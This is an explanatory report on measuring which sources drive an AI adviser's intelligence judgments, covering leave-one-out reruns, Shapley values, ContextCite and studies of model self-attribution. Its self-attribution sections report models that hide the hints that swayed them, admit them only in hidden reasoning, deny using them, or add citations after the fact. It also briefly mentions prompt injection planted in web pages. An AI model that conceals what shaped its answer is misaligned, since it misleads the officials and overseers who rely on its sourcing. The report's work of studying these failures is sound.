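2. Run the adviser many times with all 16 sources and record how often it reaches the judgment.
3. Withhold the officer's report and change nothing else.
4. Run the adviser the same number of times with the other 15 sources and record how often it reaches the judgment.
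5. Calculate the effect of the report:

effect = p(all sources) − p(all but one)

Here p is the share of runs that reach the judgment. The effect is 1 if the adviser always reaches the judgment with the report and never without it, and 0 if the report makes no difference. It is negative if the adviser reaches the judgment more often without a source. This may happen if one of the 16 sources is a cable saying that the army has rented civilian tanker trucks, and the official would want to know about that cable too.

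Two drafts rarely use the same words, so deciding whether they make the same judgment takes some care. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check whether two answers matched, and its results agreed strongly with those of two human annotators. Most of their questions had short factual answers, though. For an intelligence judgment, the agency could require the adviser to choose one of the probability terms in ICD 203, such as "unlikely," and compare the terms across drafts.

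Zhou and colleagues also used a much shorter version of the test. They gave a model a question along with a piece of information that pointed to a particular answer, then asked the question four more times without that information. If the model gave the suggested answer with the information but at most once in the four reruns, they labeled the information influential. They labeled it non-influential if the model gave that answer in three or four reruns, and left the case unscored if it did so in two.

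The four-rerun rule works well for labeling thousands of simple questions, but it misses moderate effects. Suppose the adviser reaches its judgment in 90 percent of runs with the officer's report and in 70 percent without it. The rule would label the report non-influential about two times in three, and influential less than 10 percent of the time.

### How many reruns are enough?

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the results vary even when nothing has changed. Suppose the adviser reaches the judgment in 18 of 20 runs with the officer's report and 14 of 20 without it. The measured effect is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. An approximate 95 percent interval, which is the range of true effects reasonably consistent with these results, is:

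0.20 ± 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10/20 + 0.70 × 0.30/20) ≈ 0.20 ± 0.24

The interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.44, so the report may matter a great deal, or the difference may be noise. With the same rates over 200 runs each, the interval is about 0.12 to 0.28, and the agency can be fairly confident that the report matters.

The agency would need about 60 runs with the report and 60 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall from 90 to 70 percent. For a fall from 90 to 85 percent, it would need nearly 700 of each. Effects that small rarely matter to an official, so a few hundred runs should usually be enough.

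The formula above fails when the adviser reaches the judgment in every run, because it then assigns that rate no uncertainty. If the adviser reaches the judgment in 20 of 20 runs, its true rate could still plausibly be as low as 84 percent, based on the Wilson interval. Abbas and colleagues used this interval for their rates, and it suits small samples better than the formula does.

Testing many sources also produces false positives. If an agency tests 40 sources and none of them affects the judgment, about two will appear to matter at the 95 percent confidence level. The agency should repeat the test with new runs before it tells an official that an unexpected source is decisive.

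These tests can take a lot of computing time. Testing 40 sources with 200 runs each, plus 200 runs with the full set, requires 8,200 runs. If the adviser spends half an hour on each answer, that is 4,100 hours of computing, although many runs can happen at once.

An agency could need fewer reruns by minimizing the model's randomness, as Abbas and colleagues did. In principle, the adviser then gives the same answer each time. But it would give that answer whether it favored the judgment slightly or strongly, so the agency would miss any effect too small to reverse the answer.

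The agency can avoid this problem if it has access to the model's word probabilities. It gives the model the original answer and calculates how likely the model was to write those words with and without the source, so the model doesn't have to write a new answer. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) defines the leave-one-out score as the fall in the logarithm of that probability when the source is removed. Scoring 40 sources takes 41 passes through the model, one with all the sources and 40 that each leave one out.

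However, this calculation covers only the exact words of the answer, and a model can reach the same judgment in different words. The calculation can also miss a source that affected a statement through an earlier sentence. In *ContextCite*'s example, a model writes that a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34. The age follows from the previous sentence, so removing the source for the birth year may not make the model any less likely to write the age.

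An intelligence draft could easily have the same problem. If it says that the depots hold three days of fuel and then that an attack is unlikely, the officer's report may seem irrelevant to the judgment when it is withheld, because the sentence about fuel is still in the draft. Rerunning the whole adviser avoids this, since the adviser has to write the fuel sentence again without the report.

### Sources that can replace each other

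Even with unlimited reruns, withholding one source at a time can miss important sources. Suppose the adviser judges an attack unlikely only if it has evidence that the depots are low on fuel and that no new fuel is arriving. The officer's report (X) is the only evidence that fuel is low. Satellite images (Y) and a railway worker's report (Z) each show that no fuel trains are running. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the adviser always reaches the judgment when it has X and at least one of Y and Z, and never otherwise.

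| Sources withheld | Sources left | Does the adviser reach the judgment? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Y and Z | No | 1 |
| Y | X and Z | Yes | 0 |
| Z | X and Y | Yes | 0 |
| Y and Z | X | No | 1 |

Without evidence about the trains, which came from both the satellite images and the railway worker, the adviser would not have reached the judgment. Withholding both sources together shows this. Someone who withheld only one source at a time would seriously mislead the official by saying that the judgment depends on the officer and that the images and the railway worker don't matter.

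It's also useful to know that either source is enough on its own, because the judgment can then rest on the satellite images if the agency withdraws the railway worker's report. But if both sources trace back to one origin, as in circular reporting, a single error could undermine both.

Testing every pair or larger group of sources quickly becomes impractical, since a file of 40 sources has 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. It is more practical to group sources that make the same point or may share an origin, and withhold each group together. An analyst would probably notice that two reports both concern fuel trains, and software could suggest other groups by comparing the sources' content, but both methods may miss some groups.

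### Shapley values

The Shapley value is another way to deal with sources that overlap. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a fair way to divide the gains from cooperation. For an AI adviser, the method adds sources one at a time and credits each with the change it makes to the adviser's judgment. A source's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order.

In the fuel example, the three sources can arrive in six orders. In each order, one source completes the evidence that the adviser needs and gets a credit of 1.

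| Order of arrival | Source that completes the evidence |
|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | Y |
| X, Z, Y | Z |
| Y, X, Z | X |
| Y, Z, X | X |
| Z, X, Y | X |
| Z, Y, X | X |

The officer's report (X) completes the evidence in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 4/6, or 2/3. The satellite images (Y) and the railway worker's report (Z) each complete it in one order, so each has a value of 1/6.

Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, give the general formula. For source i out of n sources, it is:

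value of i = Σ [k! × (n − k − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of sources other than i, including the empty set. S contains k sources, and v(S) measures how well the adviser does with only those sources. Here, v(S) is the share of runs that reach the judgment. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the sources in S arrive before i. The satellite images make a difference only when S contains only the officer's report, so their value is 1! × 1! / 3! = 1/6, as before.

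In *MaxShapley*, Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025) list four properties, and only the Shapley value has all four. The scores add up to the effect of having all the sources instead of none. Two sources that always make the same difference get the same score, and a source that never makes any difference gets zero. A source's score on the sum of two measures of the adviser's performance is the sum of its scores on each measure.

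These properties are useful for dividing a payment among publishers, as Patel and colleagues intend, but less useful to an official. A value of 1/6 for the satellite images could mean that they make a small difference of their own, or that their evidence is essential but the railway worker also provides it. The official would want to respond differently in the two cases.

A source's score also shrinks as more sources repeat its point. If nine sources reported that no fuel trains were running, the officer's report would have a Shapley value of 0.9 and each of the nine would have about 0.01. Someone who kept only the high-scoring sources would discard all nine and lose evidence that the judgment depends on. Shapley values are a reasonable way to rank a long list of sources, but the agency should still test groups of them.

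Calculating them exactly also takes a lot of computation, because it requires a result for every possible set of sources. There are 1,024 sets for 10 sources and more than a million for 20. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) describes the exact calculation as feasible only for small numbers of documents. It also warns that its method assumes independent documents, which is unrealistic because documents collected for one question tend to overlap.

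Researchers usually estimate Shapley values from a sample of sets or orders instead. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) found that removing one source at a time was reasonable when computing power was limited, but that Shapley values gave better accuracy and robustness. The paper used the scores to choose which passages to give a model, so its results may not apply to finding decisive sources.

Patel and colleagues avoid reruns. Their method breaks the answer into key points, has a language model score how well each source supports each point, and then calculates the Shapley values from those scores by simple arithmetic. On one set of questions, it agreed well with human labels of which sources were relevant and processed about 5 percent as much text as the full calculation. But the scores measure how well a source supports the answer, not whether the answer depends on it, so in the runway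 case the attaché's cable would get credit for an answer that the model would have given without it.

### How ContextCite estimates each source's effect

*ContextCite*, from 2024, is an early and influential attempt to make removal practical for long documents. It treats each sentence of the supplied text as a source and works as follows:

1. Choose a random subset of the sentences, keeping each with a probability of one half.
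2. Give the model only that subset and calculate how likely it is to write the original statement.
3. Repeat this, usually 32 times or more.
4. Fit a simple linear model that predicts the result from which sentences were present. Each sentence gets a weight, which serves as its score.

The fitting method, LASSO, sets most of the weights to zero. This suits the problem because a statement typically depends on only a few sentences, even in a long document. For the same reason, a small number of subsets can be enough. In one example, *ContextCite* needed only 32 subsets to score 98 sentences.

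The researchers tested the method on up to 1,000 examples from each of three sets of questions and news summaries, using two small models. They removed the sentences with the highest scores and measured how much less likely the original statement became. With 32 subsets, *ContextCite* matched or beat the alternatives, including removing each sentence separately. It also did well in a smaller test on a model with 70 billion parameters. The method took 32 times as much computation as writing the answer, but one set of runs can score every statement in that answer.

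*ContextCite* was also good at finding text that an attacker had planted to control the model's answer. It ranked the planted text first in 90 of 91 successful attacks of one type, and in 85 to 90 percent of attacks in two much smaller sets. This could help an intelligence agency, because an adversary who plants an instruction in a web page can determine the model's answer without anyone in the agency knowing.

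The main weakness is the assumption that the effects of different sources simply add up. *ContextCite* itself suggests that this may fail when many sources contain the same information. The fuel example shows how. Fitting a plain linear model to all eight possible subsets, without LASSO or the rescaling of probabilities that *ContextCite* uses, gives these weights:

| Method | Officer's report (X) | Satellite images (Y) | Railway worker's report (Z) |
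|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one source | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Plain linear model | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The linear model at least gives the images and the railway worker some credit. But it predicts that removing the images alone would cut the rate by a quarter, when in fact the rate would not change. It also predicts that removing both would cut the rate by half, when the adviser would never reach the judgment.

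With nine reports about the trains, the method might miss the problem. A random subset has a 1 in 512 chance of leaving out all nine, so 32 subsets have only about a 6 percent chance of including such a case. *ContextCite* recommends setting aside a few subsets to check the linear model's predictions, which is sensible but would probably miss this case for the same reason.

Comparisons with other estimates depend on the goal. *ContextCite* identified sentences with more influence than those identified by Kernel SHAP, a common way to estimate Shapley values, especially when few subsets were used. Patel and colleagues report that Kernel SHAP did best among the Shapley methods Nematov and colleagues tested. These results don't necessarily conflict, because *ContextCite* measured how much the answer's probability fell when the top sources were removed, whereas Nematov and colleagues also measured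 how closely each method matched exact Shapley values. They concluded that overlapping and interacting documents remain a significant challenge for all such methods.

### Faster methods and the model's internals

Later methods have mostly tried to reduce the cost. *AttriBoT* speeds up the removal of one source at a time in three ways:

- It saves and reuses the model's calculations for all the text before the removed source, which cuts the work roughly in half.
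- It removes whole paragraphs first, then tests individual sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered most.
- It uses a smaller model from the same family to estimate the results for the larger one.

Together these can make the calculation more than 300 times faster, which makes it about 30 times faster than writing the answer. Liu and colleagues found that the small models' scores correlated strongly with those of a 70-billion-parameter model. But a smaller model may know less and so depend on different sources. An agency could use the small model to choose which sources to test, then run the full test on the AI system that actually advises it.

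If the satellite images and the railway worker's report are in different paragraphs, removing paragraphs first may discard both, because removing either paragraph alone changes nothing. Each group should instead contain sources that support the same point, wherever they appear in the file.

Other methods use measurements taken inside the model while it writes. Most language models use a mechanism called attention, which assigns weights to earlier words as the model produces each new one. The amount of attention a source receives is an unreliable measure of its importance. In the *ContextCite* experiments, average attention worked almost as well as *ContextCite* on one model and quite poorly on the other.

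Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) improved on this in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. A model has many attention components, called heads, and only some are useful for tracing sources. The researchers removed random pieces of text from 2,000 examples and learned which heads best predicted the effects of the removals. This took about 64,000 passes through the model but had to be done only once. Scoring a new answer then took less than half the time of a single pass, and the method performed about as well as methods that need at least 32 passes.

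Their method can also trace an answer to the model's own intermediate reasoning, which may help with advisers that write long notes before they reach a judgment. *TokenShapley*, by Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, focuses on tracing smaller pieces of the answer, such as a number, year or name. An official could use a method like this to trace "three days of fuel" without tracing the whole sentence.

An agency can read a model's internals only if it runs the model itself or the company gives it access. Anyone who can choose the adviser's sources can rerun the source removal test without that access. The attention method is also trained on removal experiments and adds up the effects of separate sources, so it probably has the same trouble with sources that can replace each other. It works best as a fast way to predict what removal would show.

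### Replacing a source instead of deleting it

The agency could change the officer's report rather than delete it, so that it says the depots hold fuel for thirty days instead of three. If the adviser then judges an attack more likely, it has used the number in the report.

Deleting passages can give a different result from replacing a value in them, as the false-date experiments by Abbas and colleagues show. For 220 claims, one of their models could give the original value without any passages, so deleting them would not have changed those answers. But when the passages contained a false value, the model gave that value in 191 of the 220 cases.

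Deleting the report shows what would happen if the agency withdrew it, while replacing it shows what would have happened if it had said something else. Deletion is therefore the better match for a recall, but an official who suspects that the officer is lying about the fuel may want both results.

Abbas and colleagues also tested whether deletion could identify claims that came from built-in knowledge, using their replacement experiment as the standard. They measured this by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *ContextCite* scored 0.507 on one model, and removing one passage at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across six models. The researchers think deletion does poorly because the model can often give the same answer from its other passages or from built-in knowledge. This is a reason not to use deletion to find out where a claim came from, but it doesn't cast doubt on the result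 when an adviser's judgment does change after a source is removed.

The best methods in that comparison scored about 0.79 on average. They measured how much the passages changed the model's probabilities at the word in question, such as a date. But Abbas and colleagues found that these methods mainly detected what the model already knew, and they did not consider the methods accurate enough to act on.

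Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, found little difference between replacing and deleting in a different task. They used 80 pairs of summaries, one with a particular fact and one without it. They replaced or deleted that fact in the source document and measured how much less likely each summary became. A large fall suggested that the summary included the fact. Across four models, a single replacement had an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.78, and deletion between 0.73 and 0.79. Deleting an unrelated part of the document scored about 0.5, which suggests that the method was not just reacting to any change.

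Averaging the results of up to three different replacements raised the scores by about 0.05. An agency could likewise try ten, thirty and sixty days in the officer's report so that its conclusion doesn't depend on one choice. However, the scores fell to about 0.6 when the researchers corrected for the effect of rewording the fact without changing its meaning, so some of the apparent dependence was on wording. An agency can check for this by giving the adviser a paraphrase of the officer's report and seeing whether the judgment stays the same, as it should.

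Any version of the test requires finding every copy of the information. Abbas and colleagues at first changed dates in the passages but not in the titles, where a model could still read the true date. The uncorrected titles roughly doubled the measured rate of answers from built-in knowledge. An agency could make the same mistake by withholding the officer's report but leaving in a cable that quoted it.

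Deletion is probably the better default for intelligence work, because it is simple and matches what happens when an agency withdraws a report. An agency that also uses replacement has to keep the altered reports out of its real files, where someone could mistake them for intelligence.

### Turning the results into a source summary statement

Suppose the agency does the full test on the judgment about the army, with 200 runs per condition. This time, the adviser doesn't always need the same evidence.

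| Source withheld | Runs that reach the judgment | Effect | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 of 200 | | |
| Logistics officer's report | 62 of 200 | 0.59 | 0.51 to 0.67 |
| Satellite images | 176 of 200 | 0.02 | −0.04 to 0.08 |
| Railway worker's report | 178 of 200 | 0.01 | −0.05 to 0.07 |
| Satellite images and railway worker's report | 84 of 200 | 0.48 | 0.40 to 0.56 |
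| Cable on civilian tanker trucks | 194 of 200 | −0.07 | −0.12 to −0.02 |

An official shouldn't have to interpret this table in a morning brief. The agency could put it in an annex for reviewers and write a source summary statement such as:

> This judgment depends most on the logistics officer's report (endnote 1), and the AI adviser usually did not reach it without that report. The officer has reported to us for only five months and hopes for asylum. The judgment also depends on evidence that no fuel trains are running. Satellite images (endnote 2) and a railway worker (endnote 3) both provide this evidence, and either is nearly always enough. A cable saying that the army has rented civilian tanker trucks (endnote 4) counts slightly against the judgment. Withholding any one of the other 12 sources made no measurable difference.

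The final sentence comes from the officer's source descriptor because the test measures how much a report affects the adviser, not whether it should. The statement leaves out the percentages because an official who read that the adviser reached the judgment in 31 percent of runs without the officer's report could easily mistake that figure for the chance of an attack.

The agency should not tell the official that the other 12 sources are irrelevant, because some of them could still matter in a combination that nobody tested.

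## Can AI advisers say which source changed their answer?

Rerunning an AI adviser hundreds of times for each source is slow, and an official who receives a finished brief usually can't do it. Asking the adviser which sources its judgment depended on would be much easier. Researchers call the adviser's answer self-attribution. An accurate self-attribution would name the logistics officer's report if the judgment would change without it. In the runway case, it would leave out the attaché's cable, because the model would have given the same answer anyway.

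### How to score self-attribution

In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues tested whether models can say which source changed their answer. Each prompt contained a question and a user's suggestion, such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure." The model had to end its answer with a line naming any information the answer depended on, or "none." The researchers used the four-rerun rule to decide whether the suggestion had been influential, and labeled it non-influential if the model's original answer did not match it.

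A model can leave out a suggestion that changed its answer (an omission) or credit one that made no difference (a false attribution). Suppose a general tells an AI adviser that the army won't attack, and the adviser agrees. An official using the adviser needs to know whether it reached that view independently or because of what the general said. An omission makes the general's opinion look like two separate opinions, while a false attribution hides the fact that the adviser agreed independently.

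Balanced accuracy gives both mistakes equal weight:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of influential suggestions credited + share of non-influential suggestions not credited)

Suppose 20 of 100 suggestions are influential. An adviser credits 11 of those 20 and 18 of the other 80. Its balanced accuracy is ½ × (11/20 + 62/80) ≈ 0.66. An adviser that always wrote "none" would be right 80 times out of 100, but its balanced accuracy would be ½ × (0 + 1) = 0.50. Guessing at random also scores 0.50 on average, as does crediting every suggestion.

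### What frontier models disclosed

Zhou and colleagues tested eleven frontier models on 1,708 questions, roughly half of them trivia and half about popular misconceptions. They asked each question once with a correct suggestion and once with a wrong one.

| Model | Influential suggestions credited | Non-influential suggestions credited | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
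| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19% | 5% | 0.57 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 | 16% | 3% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 nano | 20% | 9% | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 3% | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

Nine of the eleven models usually did not disclose that a suggestion had influenced their answer. GPT-5 mini disclosed this most often, but it credited suggestions almost as often when they made no difference, so users can learn very little from its statements. When the final line named nothing, the model disclosed elsewhere in the response that it had followed an influential suggestion in at most 3 percent of the cases checked.

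These models didn't often follow wrong suggestions, which were influential in 0.6 to 5.9 percent of cases on trivia and 3.1 to 11.8 percent on misconceptions, depending on the model. But the models already knew most of the trivia answers. An AI adviser knows much less about last week's fuel deliveries, so its judgments probably depend more on what people give it.

The results also varied with how the information reached the model. In a smaller test on eight of the models, Zhou and colleagues put the answer in the system prompt, which holds standing instructions that the user normally doesn't see. When they labeled it an answer key, Gemini 3.1 Pro credited it in 92 percent of the cases where it influenced the response and in none of the cases where it didn't. When they presented it as a neutral note, the model credited it nearly every time, whether or not it influenced the response. An agency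 therefore can't assume that the results of a self-attribution test on one kind of input hold for others.

### Admissions that stay in the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but researchers have doubted for several years that this text shows what the answer depended on. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) reviews the main findings. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that a biased prompt could sway a model's answer without the model mentioning it in its reasoning. Lanham and colleagues found that models could still reach the right answer after researchers cut short or corrupted their reasoning, which suggests that some of the reasoning was justification after the fact. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models often failed to mention misleading hints that had influenced them. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that some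 models denied seeing hints they were using.

Young compared the reasoning with the visible answer in 12 open models. The models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. In 10,506 cases, the model chose the wrong answer the hint pointed to.

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
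| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The share of cases in which the hint appeared only in the reasoning, and not in the answer, ranged from 19.6 percent for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7 percent for Step-3.5-Flash. Models were more open about following a professor than about using improperly obtained information. The professor was mentioned in both the reasoning and the answer in 59 percent of cases, while the improperly obtained information was mentioned only in the reasoning in 63 percent.

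Young's method was fairly crude. It searched for keywords such as "professor" or "leaked," so it missed paraphrases and counted any mention as an acknowledgment. It also counted every answer that matched the hint as influenced by it, though a model might have made some of those mistakes without the hint. Still, mentions that appeared only in the reasoning were about 120 times as common as mentions that appeared only in the answer, and better keywords would be unlikely to reverse that.

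One possible remedy is to train models to admit the influence in their reasoning, but when Zhou and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the admissions did not carry over to its final statement. For each influential suggestion in the training data, they added a sentence to the model's reasoning saying that the suggestion was shaping its answer. After training, the reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.74, but the final statement stayed at 0.50. The training examples still contained the model's original final lines, which were often "none," so the researchers repeated the training without teaching the model to copy those lines. The final statement then credited none of the 52 influential suggestions in the main test.

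The official reads only the brief, not the model's reasoning. An agency that runs its own model could save that reasoning and have analysts read it, but the company behind a commercial model may not show it.

### Citations added after the fact

A citation can mislead in the same way if the model adds it after settling on the answer. In the 2024 planted-word experiment by Wallat and colleagues, the 57 percent rate was for documents that were relevant to the question but that the model had not cited. The rate for randomly chosen documents was only 12 percent, so the model didn't cite just any document that contained the right words.

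They also reported 55 percent for documents that the model had already cited for a different statement, but Khan and Bhuyan give a reason to doubt that figure. In their version of this test, the model cited such documents 79 to 90 percent of the time after the claim was planted, down from 100 percent before, because they had selected only documents that the model cited. When they counted only citations attached to the planted claim, the effect was 11 to 20 percentage points. They also point out that a planted passage contains the words of the claim, so a model that cites it may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages.

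According to Wallat and colleagues, a model that answers from built-in knowledge should either cite itself or give no citation. Current training gives models little reason to do so. Khan and Bhuyan note that the search agents they tested earned a reward for a correct answer, regardless of which passage the agents cited. Khan and Bhuyan suggest planting words during training as well, and penalizing the model when its citation follows the planted words.

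### Training models to name what changed their answers

Zhou and colleagues trained a model on its own answers after correcting only the last line of each, which stated what had influenced the answer. They used four reruns to find out which information had been influential. If a suggestion had been influential, they named it in the last line and added, "I would not have given this answer without it." Otherwise, they wrote "none."

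Training on the corrected lines raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy on user suggestions from 0.49 to 0.86 in the main test, and a 14-billion-parameter model's from 0.80 to 0.90. On the larger set of questions that the frontier models answered, the two trained models scored 0.79 and 0.81, well above GPT-5.5's 0.66. When the researchers shuffled the corrected lines among the examples, the 8B model scored only 0.50, so learning to write a plausible last line does not explain its gain. Instructing the untrained model to name only information that would have changed its answer raised its score to only 0.56.

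The figure of 0.86 makes the result look somewhat better than it is. A simple rule that credits the suggestion whenever the answer matches it scores between 0.76 and 0.89, because a model seldom gives the wrong answer that a user suggested unless the suggestion influenced it. But users can already see whether the answer matches their suggestion. It is harder to tell whether a matching answer depended on the suggestion, and the simple rule scores 0.50 on that task. The trained 8B model did better, scoring 0.77 in the main test and 0.74 on the larger set.

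The trained model was still wrong in 339 of 2,121 cases, or about one in six, across user suggestions and five other kinds of information. The researchers examined 50 errors of each type:

- In 48 of the 50 false attributions, the model would have given the same answer anyway. For example, it knew that a game of Monopoly has 32 houses, but told a user who had suggested 32 that it would not have given this answer otherwise.
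- In 32 of the 50 omissions, the model presented a borrowed answer as its own knowledge. Without a suggestion, it said four times out of four that Patrick Duffy played Bobby Ewing in *Dallas*. When a user suggested J.R. Ewing, it gave that answer and wrote "RELIED ON: none."

Both errors were more common when the model was unsure of the answer, which is also when a reader most needs the statement.

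The training must also cover many kinds of source. A version trained only on user suggestions became worse at crediting search results, falling from 0.72 to 0.53. A version trained on four kinds of information improved on all four, and partly on kinds it had not seen. Its balanced accuracy also rose from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84 on longer passages that argued for a wrong answer, which are probably the closest thing in the study to an intelligence report. This was mainly because it credited fewer passages that had not changed its answer. It barely improved on notes in the system prompt, where an agency might well put standing guidance for its adviser.

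Other researchers have also had some success with training. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, inserted a word or a user's opinion into a question and checked whether the model's decision changed. For example, adding "secretly" to a story about someone who stays late to finish a colleague's report could make the motive look selfish. They rewarded two 8B models for mentioning the insertion if and only if it had changed the decision. The correlation between an insertion's influence and whether the model mentioned it rose from near zero to as much as 0.66, and reached 0.69 on a set of questions the models had not trained on. Models trained on one type of insertion did much worse on the other.

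Zhou and colleagues tried the same kind of reward on Qwen3-8B and got 0.51, which does not necessarily contradict the earlier result. About 79 percent of the answers in their training run did not depend on the suggestion, so a model that always wrote "none" would already earn most of the reward. They also left out other parts of the original method, and they draw no conclusion about it. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) used a different method and also found improvements, including some signs of transfer to new tasks. Training can therefore probably improve self-attribution, at least in small models, but whether it works in much larger ones is still unknown.

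### Are explanations better than these results suggest?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, they argue that a faithful explanation should help people predict what the model will do in similar cases. For instance, a model decided whether a patient had heart disease and explained why. Five other models then predicted its answer for a similar patient, with and without seeing the explanation.

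The explanations helped for all 18 models tested, eliminating 11 to 37 percent of the prediction errors. They also helped more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones, so models seem to have information about themselves that outsiders lack. However, 5 to 15 percent of explanations were so misleading that all five predictions were wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. But when the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

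This doesn't really conflict with the findings of Zhou and colleagues. An explanation can describe fairly well how a model weighs age and blood pressure, yet leave out the remark that changed its decision. An AI adviser's explanation might help an official predict how its advice would change if the depots were fuller, but not reveal that the adviser was repeating the general's opinion.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the usual tests. They argue that any explanation in words has to compress what happened inside the model, so one that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than false. To test this, they had three small models answer the same question many times. With 16 attempts, one model had about a 90 percent chance of mentioning a professor's hint at least once, while the other two stayed below 50 percent. More attempts made little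 difference when the hint was in metadata or in marks beside the answer.

An omission probably doesn't make the rest of an explanation worthless, but that doesn't help much with sourcing. An official receives only one brief, and if it leaves out the decisive source, the official is equally uninformed whether the explanation was false or just incomplete.

### What a model's source report rests on

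When a model attributes its answer to a document, it could be using stored information about how it produced the answer, or only checking that the document agrees with it. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell these apart in *Context or Knowledge*. A model stores the results of its calculations for each word it reads or writes and uses them to produce later words. The stored results for a word depend on everything before it, so the same question produces different results when it follows a different document.

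The researchers gave four open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, a one-sentence document and a question. In one example, the document was "The capital of France is Tokyo" and the question was about France's capital. The model answered from the document or from its own knowledge. The researchers edited the stored results and then asked where the answer had come from.

1. They deleted the document or replaced it with another. The model's report never changed, even though it could quote the replacement.
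2. They left the document alone and copied in the stored results for the question and answer from another run, which had the same words but a different document. The report followed the copied results every time.
3. In the two smaller models, they found a pattern in the stored results that separated runs with a supporting document from runs with an irrelevant one. Adding or subtracting enough of this pattern reversed 98.9 to 100 percent of reports, whereas random changes of the same size reversed at most 1.1 percent.
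4. They applied the same pattern while the model was still answering. This switched the answer itself between the document's version and the model's own knowledge in 51 to 85 percent of cases.

In these tests, the models' reports depended on some trace left by the process of answering, rather than on inventing a source afterwards by comparing the answer with the document. This is encouraging, because an accurate report needs such a trace.

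It does not show that the models' source reports are accurate. Afendulev and colleagues kept only runs in which the model gave the answer and source report they expected, and they say the trace might record only that a relevant document was available, not that the model used it. In one of their conditions, for example, the document said that the capital of France is Paris, and the models named the document as their source. But the researchers had already checked that each model could answer correctly without it, so a source removal test would probably have found that the document made no difference. In the runway case, a model that behaved this way would credit the attaché's cable.

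The timing of the question could matter too. A review agent that sees only the finished draft lacks the original model's stored results, so it presumably has to guess the sources from the text. An agency that wants self-attribution should therefore ask the model that wrote the judgment while the material it used is still in its context.

### From short answers to long assessments

These experiments used questions with short answers and mostly supplied one piece of information at a time. An assessment of an army's intentions may draw on 40 reports and have no single correct answer. None of the experiments tested whether a model can identify which of those 40 reports affected its assessment.

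Zhou and colleagues ran a limited test of this by giving models two pieces of information that pointed to different answers. Training raised the 8B model's score from 0.64 to 0.75. The main problem was omissions. When the influential piece was another AI's answer, the trained 8B and 14B models credited it in only 8 to 9 percent of cases. This could be a serious weakness in a system where a lead agent writes the report from its sub-agents' answers.

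Training on reruns also carries over their weaknesses. A model that learned the labels perfectly would leave out both the satellite images and the railway worker's report, because withholding either one alone would not change the answer.

For a single piece of information, one rerun without it is still more reliable than any of the models' self-attributions. It matched the four-rerun labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, which is slightly inflated because the rerun was one of the four. When the stakes are high, Zhou and colleagues recommend using self-attribution alongside such reruns, not in place of them. They did not test how people respond to the statements, but warn that a reader may take "none" as proof that the model answered from its own knowledge. An agency could reasonably use an adviser's statement to decide which sources to withhold first, as long as it also tests some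 that the statement leaves out.

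## When does the source removal test mislead?

A source removal test does not show where an unchanged judgment came from, whether the adviser should have given more weight to a source that made no difference, or whether a decisive source deserved its influence. An official who uses the results to answer those questions can be misled, even if the agency has done enough reruns and grouped the sources that can replace each other.

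### When the model already knows the answer

In the runway case, the adviser's judgment rests on an old directory that nobody has checked, so the adviser would give the same answer however often the agency withheld the attaché's cable. The test result would be correct, but an official could easily misread it as showing that the cable is worthless, or that the judgment must be solid because it survived.

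This problem is larger for stronger models. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, had AI agents answer questions from a library of Wikipedia passages, then deleted every passage that could answer the question and asked again. Any correct answer in the second round had to come from built-in knowledge. These are the results for one set of 257 questions:

| Model | Correct with all passages | Correct without the relevant passages |
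|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 31.5% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.6% | 14.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46.7% | 35.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.1% | 41.6% |

Without the passages, Qwen3-8B lost most of its correct answers, while Opus 5.5 lost less than a quarter of its own. A removal test would make the same passages look essential to Qwen3-8B and mostly unused by Opus 5.5.

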